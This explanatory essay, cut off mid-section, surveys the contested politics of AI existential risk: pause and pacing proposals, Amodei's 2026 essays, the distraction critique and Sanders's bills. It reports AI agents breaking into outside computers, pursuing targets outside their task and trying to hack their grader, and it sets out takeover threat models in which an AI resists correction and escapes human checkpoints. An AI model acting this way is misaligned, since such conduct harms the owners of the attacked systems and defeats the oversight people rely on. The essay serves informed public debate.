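# Why existential-risk framings of AI are contested across political and cultural perspectives

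## The claim of existential risk and the proposals to pause AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term roughly this meaning in 2002, and people have since applied it to asteroids, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence. Those who apply it to AI hold that systems more capable than people could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Many of them conclude that companies or governments should slow, pause or forbid the development of such systems. People disagree about whether AI poses a risk of extinction, whether extinction is the right way to describe what is wrong with AI, who is to blame, and who has the right to decide on the remedy.

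### How the argument runs

The usual argument has four steps.

1. AI systems come to surpass people at almost all intellectual tasks, including planning, persuasion and AI research itself. The common name for such a system is superintelligence.
2. The aims of these systems do not reliably match ours. Developers do not write a model's aims into its code. They train it by rewarding outputs that score well, and a model can learn to produce those outputs while steering, in new circumstances, toward something else.
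3. People lose control. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any aim, so a capable system with the wrong aim will tend to acquire them and to resist correction.
4. Nobody can undo the loss, because people would have to win control back from something that plans better than they do.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation focused on existential risk from AI, holds that a misaligned superintelligence would strip people of power and kill them all, either deliberately or "as a side-effect of other operations" (quoted in Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025, *The Stories We Govern By*). On this view, an AI could do this without hating people, as long as it was competent and indifferent to them.

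Some steps in the argument have more evidence than others. AI capabilities are easy to observe and have been rising quickly. There is now some evidence of mismatched aims too, since models from several companies broke into outside computer systems during tests in the summer of 2026. No incident can confirm the last step, an irreversible loss of control, in time to be useful, because any loss that people managed to reverse would not count. People who accept this step do so by reasoning from the earlier ones.

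Arguing from the danger of AI to a slowdown requires one more premise, that safety work needs time. Carlsmith (2026) builds his case on this premise in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He works at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, but writes in a personal capacity. He argues that if developers lack the time, at each stage, to make sure that the next generation of systems won't destroy humanity, then humanity is destroyed, even if AI does most of the safety research. If people grant that such a scenario is realistic but still oppose all restraint, he says, their position for that scenario amounts to "our plan is to die".

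This is effective against someone who accepts the scenario and has no competing concerns. Most opponents do have some, and Carlsmith lists many of them himself: restraint can concentrate power, centralise AI development, let authoritarian regimes gain ground, and provoke a backlash without improving safety. Some of these harms could be comparable to the danger itself. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe under the definition above, so a system of control strong enough to stop AI everywhere could itself pose an existential risk.

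Proponents also cite routes to existential catastrophe that don't require a misaligned system. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Misuse requires only that a system do what a malicious person asks. Economic disruption fits the definition of existential risk less well, because it would have to leave most people permanently without income or power, rather than cause a bad decade for employment.

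### Pause, ban and pacing

A pause is a temporary halt to developing AI above some level of capability or computing power. A ban has no end date and usually aims at superintelligence. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The main proposals since 2023 include all three:

- **March 2023, a pause.** An open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.
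- **October 2025, a ban.** A public statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it.
- **July 2026, pacing.** In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, meaning those that build the most capable general-purpose models, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.
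- **September 2026, pacing.** Amodei published his essay calling on the industry to slow down.
- **September 2026, a ban.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress.
- **November 2026, pacing.** Amodei followed up with principles for legislation and some voluntary steps.

The employees who signed the statement, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, asked for the ability to slow AI development, but not for a slowdown yet. They argued that no company or country will slow down alone while its competitors carry on.

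The proposals differ in practice on how work would resume. Carlsmith calls a plain halt "red-lighting" and the approval of further steps, once someone has shown them to be safe, "green-lighting". A halt is simpler to agree on, but it becomes less effective each year. Governments can track advanced chips, which come from a very specific supply chain, far more easily than they can track research into better algorithms. As algorithms improve, any computing power that has escaped the halt yields more capable AI. Green-lighting avoids an indefinite stop but is harder to negotiate, because to judge a system's safety, international inspectors would probably have to see the algorithms that each country most wants to keep secret.

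### Amodei's essay of September 2026

The most widely discussed of these documents came from the head of a company that was itself competing to build AI. Earlier that week, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data). *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces posts in which Coxon wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. His testimony is good evidence of what insiders believe, but it doesn't settle whether they are right.

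Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress. He writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. In his view, the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, and studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine" for such research, and believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

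Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, chiefly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. Amodei thinks this loop, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results if left unchecked. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed individual members for the group's success, and tried to break into the program that graded them.

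Amodei admits that the damage was slight. He fears that in six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a catastrophe, though well short of an existential one. His case for existential risk depends on his expectation that the damage will then keep growing as capabilities do.

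Amodei's plan has three parts. First, each frontier company should give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, ongoing, employee-like access so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to giving them this access without waiting for anyone else. Frontier companies in democratic countries should then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

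Every part of the plan involves governments. He wants them to require other companies to admit evaluators, and to clear the legal obstacles to coordination, since a court could see competitors who agree to hold back a product as a cartel. He also wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his reasoning that development in democracies can slow only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. That lead is the time available for safety work. Anthropic had argued elsewhere that the democracies' lead in computing power comes from American and allied innovation and the export controls that protect it. On this reasoning, chip controls make the slowdown possible, and relaxing them would shorten it.

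Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that the same systems will obey the Chinese state. This is not quite fair, because Amodei's passage covers both cases. Chinese projects might run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, or they might avoid them and use AI to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard's stronger objection is that it is unclear what a lead consists of, since one country may have the better model while the other has more robots, factories and engineers. Unless the lead can be measured, nobody can say how much slowing it permits.

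Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the heads of OpenAI and xAI, backed the essay's call for a slowdown on the day it appeared, according to Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering a slower pace. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters. He counts Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia as a dissenter, based on remarks Huang made two days before the essay appeared.

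These men endorsed slowing AI development in principle. Three days later, Leicht and Singer (2026) reported in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, that the rest of the industry had said little about the terms. Companies had not yet agreed whether "paced" development means a limit on capabilities, on computing power, or on the share of resources that goes into new systems. Methods for verifying any such limit were at an early stage, and neither President Trump nor the Chinese government wanted a slowdown.

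### The November follow-up

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for US legislation: mandatory risk assessments, outside tests and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit that keeps AI from improving itself without human involvement, and a slower pace for the frontier as a whole. He also repeated that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely.

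Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the principles. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The government could block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum. States could go further in most areas, and companies would still be liable in court for harm they cause through carelessness. For the Chinese side of the problem, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three measures that he backs: MATCH,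 AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Anthropic's own steps were smaller. It paused some model launches and began working with embedded evaluators. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

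Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, builds forecasting models of AI progress, and its estimates look very different:

| Measure | Estimated delay (median) |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated; about 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
| 60 to 90-day wait, required by law from January 2027 | about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |

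The six weeks shrink to days because research continues while the training run is on hold. Lifland stresses that the longer estimates are uncertain, and thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. He and Amodei can both be right, because Amodei measures the delay by how much ground Anthropic loses to its rivals, and Lifland by how much time everyone else gains. Proponents of pacing want a law broadly because a step can put a company at a serious disadvantage and still do very little for the world.

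Some who accept the existential argument think even the law would fall short. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work will make the risks small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing to slow to 50, but revised this to 85 after the November essay. In his view, the only safe course is to stop the car. The underlying factual disagreement is about how long it takes to learn to align a superintelligence. Pacing within the American lead makes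 sense if a year or two is enough, but it would not achieve its own aim if the work takes ten.

### What a frame does

The disputants so far have shared a description of the problem, but most critics in the debate over AI risk do not share it. Sociologists analyze such disagreements in terms of frames. A frame is a description of what the problem is, who is to blame and what should be done. In the 1980s, David Snow and Robert Benford, who studied how social movements win support, distinguished three kinds of framing. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and assigns blame, prognostic framing proposes a remedy, and motivational framing gives people a reason to act. When groups promote rival frames for the same events, sociologists call it a framing contest.

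In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) looked for such contests in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI, and in 57 interviews with AI professionals. One of the three main debates they found centred on whether to slow AI down or speed it up. One way AI professionals used frames was to settle who is responsible for AI's effects on society. The data end in 2024, two years before Amodei's essay.

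People who agree about what is wrong with AI development can still disagree about the remedy. In his essay, Amodei blames a commercial race to the bottom and proposes that companies coordinate while evaluators and governments watch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees entirely about the race. But he points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. To these writers, Amodei's proposal looks like regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they were meant to restrain.

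Other critics change the diagnosis as well. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three camps, those who fear extinction, those who want to accelerate, and scholars of AI's present harms, using one manifesto for each. They conclude that all three treat the course of the technology as more or less fixed and so narrow the choices open to government. (Amodei fits this badly, since he insists that the size of the risk depends on what people choose to do.) A division by political outlook gives five viewpoints:

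- The **libertarian** viewpoint holds that concentrated state power and lost freedom to innovate are the main dangers.
- The **socialist** viewpoint locates the danger in private ownership of AI and the pursuit of profit.
- On the **developmentalist** viewpoint, the main risk for poorer countries is exclusion from AI's economic and social benefits.
- The **decolonial** viewpoint is that AI continues colonial patterns of extraction and rule, and that the word "humanity" in talk of risk hides them.
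- The **national-sovereignty** viewpoint is that each state must keep control of its own AI and accept no outside limit that favours a rival.

These labels classify arguments rather than people, who often combine several kinds of argument. For example, Amodei's rule is that democracies may slow AI development only by as much as their lead allows. This is a national-sovereignty argument, but it appears in an essay about losing control of AI.

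## The 2023 pause letter and the charge of distraction

The best-known objection to existential-risk framing is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from harms AI causes now. Versions of this distraction argument predate ChatGPT, but it became prominent in the last week of March 2023, when four researchers answered the first large public call for a pause.

### The letter

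The Future of Life Institute, whose founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2023), published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023. It asked every AI laboratory to immediately pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If laboratories couldn't arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

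The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, so that any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, audits, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

The letter didn't define "more powerful". In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, complained that it was unclear what counted. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) used a different test, "larger than GPT-4", which outsiders couldn't apply because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size. The institute added that the pause would not stop all AI research or apply to products already on the market.

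More than 1,000 people signed in the first days, among them Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most cited researchers. The count later passed 31,000. Some early names were fake, including Xi Jinping's, and the institute began to verify signatures. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave about €3.5 million.

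Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that no laboratory paused. Two months after the letter, however, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined more than 350 others in signing a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The statement did not commit its signatories to any action.

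The campaign failed to slow AI developers, but it changed what governments discussed. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. Two months later, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety.

### The reply from researchers the letter cited

The first work in the letter's references was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Its title refers to the idea that such models string words together by probability, without understanding them. Its listed authors objected within days. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), Gebru, Bender and colleagues put three present harms first:

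- companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a few;
- synthetic media spread, reproducing oppression and damaging the supply of reliable information;
- power concentrates in a few hands, which worsens inequality.

Instead of a pause, they wanted regulation that enforces transparency. Companies would have to disclose when media is synthetic, document their training data and model designs, and be accountable for what their products produce. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including immigrants under automated border surveillance, gig workers, artists, and the workers who filter disturbing outputs.

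Gebru and colleagues wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. This overstates the case, since the letter asked about propaganda and lost jobs and proposed watermarks, which the critics also supported. But it did not mention exploited workers or stolen data. Both sides wanted companies to be liable for harm and opposed leaving the decisions to "unelected tech leaders". They disagreed mainly about what the problem was. The signatories feared that machines might escape control, whereas Gebru and colleagues held that describing machines this way hides the people who build and sell them. They saw the race to build larger models as a set of business decisions that regulation could change.

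### Four premises

Neither the reply nor the many articles that followed it set the distraction argument out formally. It needs roughly four premises:

1. Attention, money and legislative time are limited.
2. Talk of catastrophe takes a share of them.
3. Present harms get less as a result.
4. AI companies gain.

A parliament's calendar and a foundation's annual budget are obviously limited. Public concern is less obviously so, because it can grow. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that one worry about AI tends to feed another. Some advocates do rank extinction above other concerns, however. Tegmark said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

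The speeches and the summit show that warnings of catastrophe have won some official attention, but they seem to have influenced the public less. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce sustained mobilisation, while concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

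The claim that present harms lose out is the hardest to test, because it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. One measure is the number of research papers on each topic. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4%, and in 2025 it overtook research on AI ethics. Ethics research still kept a share of roughly 5% to 7%, and the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213. Counting only the machine-learning and language conferences, however, its share fell to 4.2%.

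Most of the new safety research was not about catastrophe either. Only 28 of 2,182 papers dealt with controlling AI systems, their scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Safety researchers should be more worried that so little of their field concerns people. Only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and just eight safety papers mention race. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the classification put most studies of social bias under ethics.

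This definition of "safety" has consequences outside research, though. Leading companies publish frameworks listing the dangers that would make them hold back a model, and most include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Of the frameworks Silva discusses, only Nvidia's and Cohere's cover discrimination. Companies therefore seldom have any duty to act on a harm that falls outside "safety", even if nobody has cut spending on it. This seems to me a better argument than the usual one about distraction, because it doesn't depend on guessing where attention would otherwise have gone.

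### The survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the premise on individuals. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely those effects were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

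| Change in average rating after existential-risk headlines | February (US) | May (US and UK) | June (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

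*Statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. In February they raised both concerns. The only result that looks like distraction is a 0.42-point fall in worry about immediate harm in May, which narrowly missed significance after correction. The fall did not recur in June, although that experiment included no Britons. In every group of the June study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

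This is good evidence that a frightening article doesn't make its readers forget about bias or lost jobs, but much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants read a handful of headlines once and gave separate ratings, so they could raise one concern without lowering another. A legislator with time for one AI bill, or a foundation with one grant to award, has to choose between them. An experiment of this kind also can't capture the effect of years of repeated coverage. Hoes put the result more cautiously than the paper's title does, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

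### Legislatures and funders

The evidence on legislators' agendas consists only of examples, and both sides cite the same ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights, labour and discrimination, but O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects that its strongest requirements applied to developers of very large models. Swoboda and colleagues cite the order as evidence that politicians had not forgotten bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic harm. These outcomes are the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts, though they come from one state in one year.

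O'Sullivan argues that money from philanthropists in effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, steered researchers toward superintelligence. These philanthropists did put significant money into AI safety. But this reduced funding for work on present harms only if they would otherwise have funded that work, and many might have given to pandemic prevention or malaria nets instead. It is more plausible that the money drew young researchers choosing a career away from present harms, since they can work on only one thing at a time.

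### Whether companies gain

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) describe several ways companies could profit from alarm about AI. Warning that a product could end civilisation also advertises its power. Costly licences and safety rules can keep out smaller competitors. Talk of "rogue" agents can excuse a company's own failures. For example, they say people discussed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an unpredictable quirk of the technology, when it should have been treated as a question of corporate security and product safety.

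Swoboda and colleagues doubt that alarm is a sensible commercial strategy. Tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, and frightening the public invites regulation. They also mention a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators, which suggests a wish to keep risks quiet. (Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute.)

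The events of 2023 fit both accounts to some extent. Company leaders ignored a letter asking for a six-month pause but signed a statement that required nothing of them, as a cynic would expect. But the letter came from outside the leading laboratories, and a company that wanted only publicity would be unlikely to choose a campaign to halt its own work. Musk is a better example for the cynics, since he signed the letter and launched a competitor to OpenAI the same year. A company can still profit from a true warning. Evidence of profit is a reason to check the company's claims and to be wary of the rules it proposes.

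### Human frailty and checkpoints

Swoboda and colleagues also reconstruct two arguments that sceptics often make alongside the distraction argument. One is the argument from human frailty, according to which AI can threaten humanity only if people design, use or regulate it badly. On this view, there are already good reasons to prevent carelessness and malice, so AI takeover scenarios need few resources of their own. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study those scenarios to learn which failings are dangerous. They add that if every possible disaster counts as human failure, the premise becomes trivial, because the same is true of any technology.

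The checkpoints argument is that a superintelligence could kill everyone only after people had made a series of mistakes. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it reach dangerous weapons and fail to switch it off. They could stop at each of these points, and the psychologist Steven Pinker shortens the argument to "don't build one."

Swoboda and colleagues think most of these checkpoints would fail once a superintelligence existed, because it could hack its way to resources, manipulate people and copy itself elsewhere. This follows if a system acquires all those abilities before anyone notices, which is part of what sceptics dispute. The decision whether to build one seems a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognise the danger in advance and cooperate. The 2023 letter was an attempt to use that checkpoint. Swoboda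 and colleagues argue that if laboratories wouldn't stop when little money was at stake, there is no good reason to expect them to stop later. This is a reason not to rely on voluntary restraint, and Gebru and colleagues could agree, since they wanted binding regulation from the start.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

The distraction argument assumes that present harms and existential risks are separate problems, which Kasirzadeh (2024) disputes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. People usually picture a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligence abruptly destroys humanity or ruins its prospects. Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative type, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over a long period until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a major effect.

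Her example is set in 2035. Convincing fakes distort elections, criminals break into connected household devices, and governments use AI to watch their citizens. People stop trusting the media and public institutions, while automated trading makes markets less stable. Each problem makes the others harder to fix. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and societies can no longer cope as they might have before.

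If this is possible, work on misinformation or surveillance also reduces existential risk, and the two groups of researchers have a reason to cooperate. The last step is the weak point, because societies have recovered from wars, depressions and epidemics, and proponents would need to explain why this collapse would be permanent. The hypothesis also doesn't settle how to divide funding between work on surveillance and work on misaligned superintelligence. Many critics would say that discrimination deserves attention whether or not it contributes to the end of civilisation.

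### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres take aim at the ideas behind existential-risk thinking. In 2024 they published a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle, an acronym for seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, which favours enhancing people through technology;
- extropianism, an early and optimistic branch of transhumanism;
- singularitarianism, the expectation of runaway technological progress;
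- cosmism, which looks to a transformed humanity spreading through space;
- rationalism, here an online community devoted to better reasoning;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority.

Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas motivate much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and that the ideas descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. In their view, the racism, ableism and other prejudices of that tradition remain widespread in the movement. They argue that this results in systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while developers use the language of safety to avoid accountability. On their account, the same people promise paradise and warn of extinction because a technology powerful enough to remake humanity would also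 be powerful enough to destroy it.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records some critics' further argument that these origins undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research. If this is meant to show that the risk isn't real, it commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by where it came from. For example, Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered the statistics of correlation, which researchers now use to detect discrimination in algorithms. The case for AI risk also doesn't depend on longtermism, because anyone who thinks AI might kill people alive today has reason enough to worry.

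If a layperson believes in the risk because many experts do, it matters whether those experts reached their view independently or absorbed it from one small, well-funded community. A shared ideology can also explain which harms a field counts as catastrophic. But the TESCREAL label covers people who disagree about a great deal, and Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether it is informative at all. Globaia, in a digest of the paper, cautions that not everyone associated with the seven movements holds all the views.

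Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of pursuing AGI. Taken literally, their proposal goes further than the 2023 letter, because it would end work that the signatories wanted only to suspend.

### The argument in 2026

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, critics revived the distraction argument within days. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting the public with a choice between apocalypse and redemption diverts attention from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called AI doom a story that the industry itself had imposed. Ball is wrong at least about the idea's origins. O'Sullivan, who is just as critical of the companies, traces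 it to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s.

Gebru now emphasizes the law more. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that executives market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to regulate themselves to escape liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture. The charge is somewhat persuasive against the companies' request for relief from antitrust law, but less so against Amodei's November principles, because they include mandatory outside audits and leave companies liable in court.

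The claim that the dangers are imaginary has aged worse than the rest of the critique. In 2023 Gebru and colleagues could dismiss "powerful digital minds" as a fantasy. But an unreliable system can be dangerous because it is also capable, and by the summer of 2026 AI agents had broken into real companies' computers. Those break-ins were a present harm as well as a warning about future ones.

The left no longer agrees on this. On the day Lennard's article appeared, Futrelle (2026) argued in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the American left-wing magazine *The Nation*, that people should be afraid and that AI should be regulated aggressively. A week later, X and Sharma (2026) granted in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, published in the Indian outlet Newslaundry, that Amodei, Altman and Musk might have selfish reasons for wanting a slowdown, but warned that dismissing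 the danger could be catastrophic.

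## Sanders's bills and the socialist argument about ownership

Left-wing writers who believe in the danger had an ally in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who calls himself a democratic socialist, introduced two bills in 2026 to restrain AI. The first would stop construction of data centres, where companies train and run AI models, and the second would ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, and as siding with the "doomers" against those who think doom is another kind of industry hype. But Sanders also holds that the danger comes from a few very rich owners, which is closer to the view of the 2023 letter's critics.

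### The data-centre moratorium

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. They presented it as a way to gain time for strong federal rules, as Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Sanders also meant it to slow AI down, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026).

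The bill would halt all building and upgrading of AI data centres from the day it became law. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts, roughly the demand of 16,000 American homes, if they have the liquid cooling or dense power supply that AI chips usually need. Existing centres could keep running, so companies could go on training models with the chips they already had. The moratorium would limit the growth of computing power without stopping research.

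The moratorium has no end date. It ends only when Congress passes one or more laws that expressly end it and that ensure the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and don't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- AI's economic gains benefit workers, through policies that prevent AI from displacing them and that share the companies' wealth with the public.
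- New data centres don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They create union jobs, and the communities affected can reject them.

These conditions go well beyond safety. Even if a superintelligence were proven to be perfectly obedient, the moratorium would stay in place until the superintelligence's owners shared the proceeds. The condition about jobs may be impossible to meet if AI becomes as capable as its developers expect, since the only sure way to prevent displacement would be to forbid employers to use it. The conditions would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium with another statute, so they matter mainly as a statement of what supporters would demand in return for lifting it.

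To address the worry that AI development would move abroad, the bill would require the Commerce Department to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for training and running AI at scale, to every country without laws comparable to those listed above. Few countries, if any, come close to having all of these laws, and the United States doesn't either. The ban would therefore at first cut off almost every country, including American allies.

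Amodei also wants to use chips as leverage, but his controls target China and are meant to preserve an American lead. Sanders's controls would apply to any country whose government doesn't protect workers and the environment roughly as he wants the US government to. This makes his bill less nationalistic than Amodei's plan but in one respect more intrusive, because the US government would judge other countries' labour and energy laws before they could buy servers.

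The bill opens with warnings that Congress would adopt as its findings. Of the ten people it cites, nine run or founded large companies, and the text gives the personal fortunes of five of them, including Musk's $826.6 billion. Six of the warnings concern work, including one about Bezos's reported plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. Only Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, estimates the chance of extinction, at 10 to 20 percent. The findings then quote the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

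Existential risk has a smaller place in the enforcement provisions. The Energy Department would have to report every quarter on each data centre's water, electricity, emissions, noise, wages, jobs and financing. It would not have to report which models companies train there or how much computing power they use, and a government trying to prevent loss of control would want to know both.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

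The second bill deals with AI models directly. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September.

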